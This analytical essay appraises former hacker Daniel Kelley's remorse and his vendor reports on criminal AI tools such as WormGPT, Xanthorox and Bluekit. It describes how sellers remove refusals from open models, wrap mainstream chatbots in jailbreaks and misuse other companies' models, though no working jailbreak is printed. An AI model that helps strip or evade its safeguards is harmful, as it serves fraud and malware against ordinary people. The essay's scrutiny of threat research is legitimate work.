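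Kelley made little money from crime because most of his victims refused to pay. He would have made many times more if TalkTalk had met his demand, and he accepts that criminals can make a lot of money. His better argument against crime also applies to those who succeed. He told Computer Weekly that they have to live with the fear of arrest and could lose everything 20 or 30 years later, because giving up crime doesn't cancel old offences. English law sets no general time limit for prosecuting serious crimes.

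Kelley's own career is a poor guide to what other young hackers could earn legally. He was living on benefits in 2022, and since then he has used his criminal past to attract clients, which hackers who stay out of trouble can't do.

### Regret for the blackmail, but not the hacking

"I don't regret the hacking aspect of what I did," Kelley told Rhysider in May 2022. He said blackmail was different because it made his offending personal, and that it ultimately sent him to prison. Three months later, Fearn reported that Kelley did not regret attacking targets such as TalkTalk, because the attacks had taught him skills he could use at work. Kelley also told Computer Weekly that practice exercises can't match the experience of illegal hacking.

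This distinction has some merit, because a blackmailer picks a person and frightens them on purpose. English law also treats blackmail as the more serious offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, compared with two years for simple unauthorised access.

But most of the measurable harm in his case came from the attacks rather than the blackmail. The college case involved no blackmail. At TalkTalk, the break-in exposed customers' data and caused most of the company's losses, and customers would have been little better off if Kelley had never sent a demand.

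Even an intruder who only looks around does some harm, because the owner has to find out what the intruder saw, copied or changed. The National Crime Agency suggests that lessons for children could compare breaking into a network to burglary. Kelley's early hacking went further than looking around. He told Rhysider that he and his associates mainly wanted to keep their access to the networks they had entered, but sometimes stole data.

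Kelley expressed a wider regret to Fearn, for the fraud and everything with "direct victims", but it's unclear how much of the objection he accepts. If he counts TalkTalk's customers among those victims, he can't consistently have no regrets about the TalkTalk attack. If he counts only the people he threatened or defrauded, he is leaving out most of the people whose data the attackers took. By 2025 he had moved some way towards the objection. He said he would tell his younger self to think about how many people reckless decisions affect, and that the way he used his curiosity was wrong, though the curiosity itself wasn't.

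### Whom he holds responsible

From 2017 to 2025, Kelley consistently described his move into crime as a drift. He told Motherboard that there was nobody around to tell him he was doing wrong, and Computer Weekly that he "fell into" crime. In 2025 he said he had slipped into it without realising how far he had gone. He told Rhysider that he had decided to reoffend while on bail, but when Rhysider asked whether the decision had been that clear, Kelley said it hadn't.

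Drift is a believable explanation for how a 13-year-old on a hacking forum gets into cybercrime, but a much less believable one for the blackmail, because Kelley had to choose each victim and write each demand. He went back to one Australian company for more money after it had paid.

In the 2025 feature he put more weight on what others had failed to do, and summed up the problem as "talent without structure". He said that no one had stopped him or shown him how to use his skills legitimately. That may be true of the adults around him before his first arrest, but the police intervened in July 2015 and he carried on. He also mentioned Microsoft's recognition there, so he had seen at least one legitimate use for his skills. This newer part of his explanation particularly suits The Hacking Games, which the feature promotes and which offers young hackers the kind of structure he says he lacked.

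## Reporting on criminal AI tools, from WormGPT to Dolphin X

Kelley began reporting on criminal AI tools through his work for SlashNext, which engaged him in the summer of 2023 to research what criminals were discussing and selling online, largely on the kind of forum he had once moderated. His report on WormGPT came out within weeks, on 13 July, and remains his best-known work.

A criminal AI tool is a chatbot or AI feature sold to people who intend to commit crimes with it. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer whatever the user types. Companies such as OpenAI train their models to refuse requests for help with crime. Some sellers get around this by removing the refusals from an open model, which anyone can download and alter. Others send their customers' requests to a mainstream chatbot along with a jailbreak, which is text written to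 get past the chatbot's refusals. A service built on jailbreaks is cheap to set up, but the company that runs the underlying model can block its access.

### From advertisement to published report

A report on a criminal AI tool usually starts with an advertisement on a forum or the messaging app Telegram. Sellers write these advertisements to attract customers, and some sellers cheat them. *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a review of four forums by another security vendor, Sophos, found users calling WormGPT and a similar tool, FraudGPT, scams. An advertisement is good evidence that someone wants to sell a tool, but not that criminals use it.

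The researcher then tries to get access, which may mean paying a criminal. Otherwise, the only evidence is the seller's own screenshots and videos. A researcher who gets access can test the tool, but one impressive answer may be the best of several, and it doesn't show whether a free chatbot would have done just as well.

Finally, the vendor publishes the report on its blog. SlashNext sold email filters, so it stood to gain if readers worried about AI-written emails. A new and dangerous tool also makes a better news story than a mediocre one, and most journalists can't test the tool themselves. The vendor therefore has little reason to run the comparison that might show the tool is mediocre, though this conflict of interest doesn't make a report false.

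### The WormGPT report

Kelley's report, preserved in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT*, is mainly about business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee for a payment. He began with screenshots from forums, where users recommended ChatGPT for polishing fraudulent emails, traded jailbreaks and advertised their own chatbots. He then wrote that SlashNext's team had gained access to WormGPT through a prominent forum.

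WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Kelley wrote that its maker had "allegedly" trained the model further on material that included a lot about malicious software, but had kept the datasets secret. GPT-J was small even for its time. It has six billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while GPT-3, released by OpenAI a year earlier, has 175 billion.

Kelley mentioned "tests" but published only one, in which the team asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. He called the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning", and concluded that such tools were a significant threat even in the hands of beginners. The post ended with an offer to demonstrate SlashNext's product.

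The test showed that WormGPT would write a fraudulent email when asked, but not that it was especially good at it, because Kelley didn't compare the email with one from a jailbroken ChatGPT, from unaltered GPT-J or from a human fraudster. He also didn't measure how many people the email would fool. According to the headline, cybercriminals "are using" WormGPT for these attacks, but the report didn't identify any attacks or victims.

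Some press coverage went further than Kelley. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom 'WormGPT' for business email compromise attacks* (2023) said such emails were "significantly increasing the success rate" of attacks, which he had not measured. It also dated WormGPT to 2021, apparently confusing it with GPT-J. Basan's *Black Hat AI Tools Fuel Rise in Business Email Compromise (BEC) Attacks* (2023) attributed a "dramatic rise" in these attacks to AI, but Kelley's report contains no figures on that.

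### What Krebs found a month later

In an article of 8 August, the journalist Brian Krebs traced WormGPT's seller, who called himself "Last" on HackForums, through his old usernames to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto, Portugal (Krebs on Security, 2023). Morais told Krebs that he had done about a third of the work and that roughly 200 customers had paid. Licences cost between €500 and €5,000.

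Morais also told Krebs that WormGPT "has no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks". He had reason to play it down, because a journalist had just identified him and he was trying to rebrand the service as uncensored rather than criminal. He said he was already blocking some subjects and working on blocking business email compromise. But in late July he had still been telling forum users that it could write malware most antivirus products would miss.

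His admission is still believable, because it was bad for sales and fits what Kelley had written. Kelley described WormGPT as similar to ChatGPT but without ethical limits. They disagreed about how much the missing limits mattered. Krebs's article reproduced the test email, and two readers commented that it was full of the usual warning signs. They knew the email was fake, so their reaction doesn't show whether an accounts department would have paid, but it does show how subjective the description "remarkably persuasive" was.

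WormGPT closed the same month. According to Sophos, the closing announcement blamed media attention and said that anyone could get the same or better results by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT. Sophos says WormGPT's role in real attacks is unknown.

Other sellers then began using the WormGPT name. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) describes two such chatbots, which ran on mainstream companies' models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined another, WormGPT 4, which its sellers began advertising for $50 a month around September 2025.

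### Did Kelley discover WormGPT?

According to *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024), WormGPT's seller announced it publicly on a popular hacking forum on 28 June 2023. Kelley published his report 15 days later, though he writes on his website that he "discovered WormGPT, featured in 100+ media outlets and U.S. Congress".

Security vendors often use "discovered" to mean that they were the first to report something publicly, and the claim is reasonable in that sense. Kelley noticed the tool early, the team got access to it, and Krebs credited SlashNext's analysis. But most people outside the industry would take the word to mean that he had uncovered something hidden. In his original report, Kelley wrote, more accurately, that the team had "gained access" to the tool.

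The claim about Congress is unconfirmed. Kelley doesn't identify a hearing or document, and his wording doesn't make clear whether Congress discussed his report or only the chatbot. A Senate committee's November 2023 hearing on scams against older people is one plausible source. *Statement of Steve Weisman J.D* (Weisman, 2023), written testimony for that hearing, discusses AI-written phishing at some length but doesn't mention WormGPT or SlashNext. This doesn't disprove the claim, since someone may have mentioned either of them elsewhere in Congress, but the claim isn't reliable until Kelley gives a reference.

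### Xanthorox and the seller's word

Kelley's report on Xanthorox is the weakest of his reports on AI tools. He published it in April 2025, and a copy survives as Security Boulevard's *Xanthorox AI* (2025). The seller claimed to have built five language models from scratch, to run them on private servers and to search the web through more than 50 search engines. Kelley attributed most of this to the seller, but he called a system like this "entirely possible" and the search claim "believable", and he stated as fact that Xanthorox didn't rely on jailbreaks or altered versions of existing models.

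As far as the published evidence shows, Kelley had not tested any of it. Stephen Kowski, SlashNext's field chief technology officer, told SC Media that the team had obtained screenshots and seen some of the features in the developer's videos, but Kelley didn't tell his readers this.

Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, later tried the service. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, they reported that it wrote clear, working malicious code but fell short of its advertising in most other ways. Its web search only returned an error. The chatbot readily disclosed its hidden instructions, which included a jailbreak that a seller who had really built the model would not have needed. When asked, the chatbot said it ran on Google's Gemini. A chatbot can be wrong about that, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using the company's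 models in breach of its rules.

So the claim that most set Xanthorox apart from earlier tools was false or at least badly misleading. The seller may have changed the system between Kelley's post and the test, and the search may once have worked. But according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe*, the seller had also admitted on Telegram to using versions of Claude and DeepSeek, which are other companies' models.

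Kelley had hedged by writing that even if Xanthorox fell short, the technology to build something like it was available. That was already true before anyone advertised Xanthorox, so it isn't evidence about the tool. He later told Scientific American that Xanthorox was a more sophisticated threat than its predecessors. Yael Kishon of the threat intelligence firm KELA had seen no discussion of it on other criminal forums and doubted that it was very active, but Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, thought it could become quite powerful.

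The post's wording became more confident when Varonis republished it after buying SlashNext. Kelley had written that Xanthorox "presents itself as" an all-in-one hacking tool and could "reportedly" search the web. Varonis' *Xanthorox AI* (October 2025) says that it "is" such a tool and "can" search the web. An editor may have made these changes to tidy the prose, but Kelley's name is on the page. Varonis has not added a correction about Google's models.

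### Whether the reports help the sellers

Critics of this kind of research say it gives criminals free advertising, and Xanthorox is the best evidence for that. Its developer first worried about the media attention, then boasted about it and raised the monthly price from $200 to $300. When he opened an online store, he cited Kelley's post there "like a product endorsement", as Scientific American put it. Kelley had written that the tool "hits most of the marks" for an attacker, which made the post easy to use that way. The developer had sold at least 13 subscriptions by then, but nobody knows how many of the buyers had read Kelley's post or any other coverage.

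WormGPT is evidence that publicity can also hurt a criminal tool. If its developer gave the real reason for closing it, publicity shut the service down within weeks. Sophos also found a forum user suggesting that others avoid WormGPT because it had received so much attention. Publicity may put off experienced criminals, who value secrecy, while attracting beginners. But the WormGPT name became famous, and later sellers profited from it.

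The usual argument for reporting on these tools is that defenders need early warning. Sancho and colleagues argue that researchers should "watch, not fear" them, so that they know what criminals can really do. Their own work shows the benefit, because they sent their findings to Google, which could act on them. Kelley's WormGPT report also gave sensible advice on training staff and flagging emails from outsiders who pose as executives. That advice helps whether or not a chatbot wrote the email.

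This defence works better for tested reports than for untested ones. A company can't do much with a list of features that may not exist, and a warning doesn't have to repeat the seller's claims in such detail. Kelley could have given readers nearly all the useful information about Xanthorox by reporting that someone was selling it, that SlashNext had seen only screenshots and videos, and that the seller's claims were unverified.

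Trend Micro and Sophos sell security products too, and the Xanthorox review recommends one of Trend Micro's. A commercial interest therefore doesn't force a vendor to exaggerate. Sceptical research can also attract customers by showing that the company knows its subject.

### SpamGPT, Bluekit and Dolphin X

Kelley's later reports concern crime kits with an AI feature rather than chatbots, and his two from 2026 are more careful.

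| Tool | Date of report | What Kelley worked from | Test of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | July 2023 | Access to the chatbot | One published email |
| Xanthorox | April 2025 | Screenshots and the seller's videos | None |
| SpamGPT | September 2025 | Advertisement and screenshots | None |
| Bluekit | April 2026 | Access to the kit | One phishing campaign draft |
| Dolphin X | July 2026 | Control panel, run in a lab | None |

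SpamGPT was a $5,000 kit for sending phishing emails in bulk, with a dashboard like that of an ordinary email marketing service and an AI assistant to write the messages. In Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025), Kelley relied largely on the seller's claims. The seller guaranteed delivery to inboxes at Gmail, Outlook and other providers, and Kelley repeated this as fact, writing that the kit "engineers bulk email that lands in the inbox". The screenshots are evidence that the dashboard existed, but he reported no test of email delivery or the AI assistant.

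Kelley tested Bluekit, a phishing kit with more than 40 imitation websites, a step missing from the SpamGPT report. Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) describes how the team got into the kit and asked its AI assistant for a campaign against the security chief of an invented company. The result was less polished than they had expected, an outline with generic links, a placeholder for the QR code and text that still needed work. The menu also offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the team could use only the default, a version of Meta's open Llama model with its refusals removed.

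This finding is more useful than the WormGPT verdict because it shows defenders that the AI currently adds a first draft. Kelley also wrote that the team had hoped to catch Bluekit in a real attack, but he reported none. The kit was still "AI-powered" in the headline, although its AI was the least impressive part of what he tested.

Dolphin X is malicious software that steals passwords and other data from Windows computers and lets an attacker control them remotely. Varonis' *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026) describes how the team ran the attacker's control panel in an isolated lab and recorded its network traffic. Kelley published the address of the seller's server and a digital fingerprint of the program so other researchers can look for both. He mainly advises against storing long-lived passwords and keys on computers, a precaution that requires no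 Varonis product.

He ended by noting that the team had not run the malware itself on an infected machine, so most of the abilities he described were panel options or seller's claims that he had not confirmed. The Xanthorox and SpamGPT reports needed the same note. It also applies to the "AI Profiler" in the headline, which supposedly ranks victims by value. Kelley saw its settings and the seller's description, but the ranking could come from a simple scoring formula rather than anything most people would call AI.

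Kelley wrote that Dolphin X, like SpamGPT and Bluekit before it, showed that criminals were building AI into more of their tools. Only Bluekit's AI had been tested in a published report, so the three tools are better evidence that sellers think AI attracts buyers than that AI makes the tools more effective.

Less than half of his work is about AI. Varonis lists 19 posts under his name from February 2025 to September 2026 and files seven of them under AI security. Besides the four tools, they cover deepfakes, AI that hides malicious websites from scanners, and attackers who use a company's own AI assistant to explore its systems.

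### How much AI has changed phishing

The sceptics were mostly right about what criminals were doing with AI in 2023. In *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini asked whether generative AI had disrupted the criminal underground as it had legitimate industry, and answered "No". Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the four forums it reviewed, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. The researchers warned that there could be livelier discussions in private channels.

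Kelley had overstated what WormGPT could do, but a later Trend Micro finding supports his choice of subject. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported that by May 2024 the company had found only one real criminal language model, WormGPT. The other tools were jailbreak services.

By 2026 AI had become an ordinary part of cybercrime. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a market that has moved from "malicious chatbots" to AI that speeds up routine work such as drafting phishing messages. Bluekit's assistant fits that description.

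The security company Huntress recorded 1,380% more device-code phishing in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, according to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026). In this attack, the criminal gets the victim to enter a code on a genuine Microsoft login page, which lets the criminal into the victim's account. No two messages were the same across hundreds of incidents, which Huntress took as a sign that AI had written them.

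Huntress sells protection against such attacks, and its figure covers one technique that may have been rare to begin with. The company inferred the use of AI from the variety of the messages and linked much of the increase to phishing kits that criminals rent by subscription, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Still, it supports Kelley's 2023 warning that AI would help unskilled criminals send convincing messages, though he based that warning on a single email.
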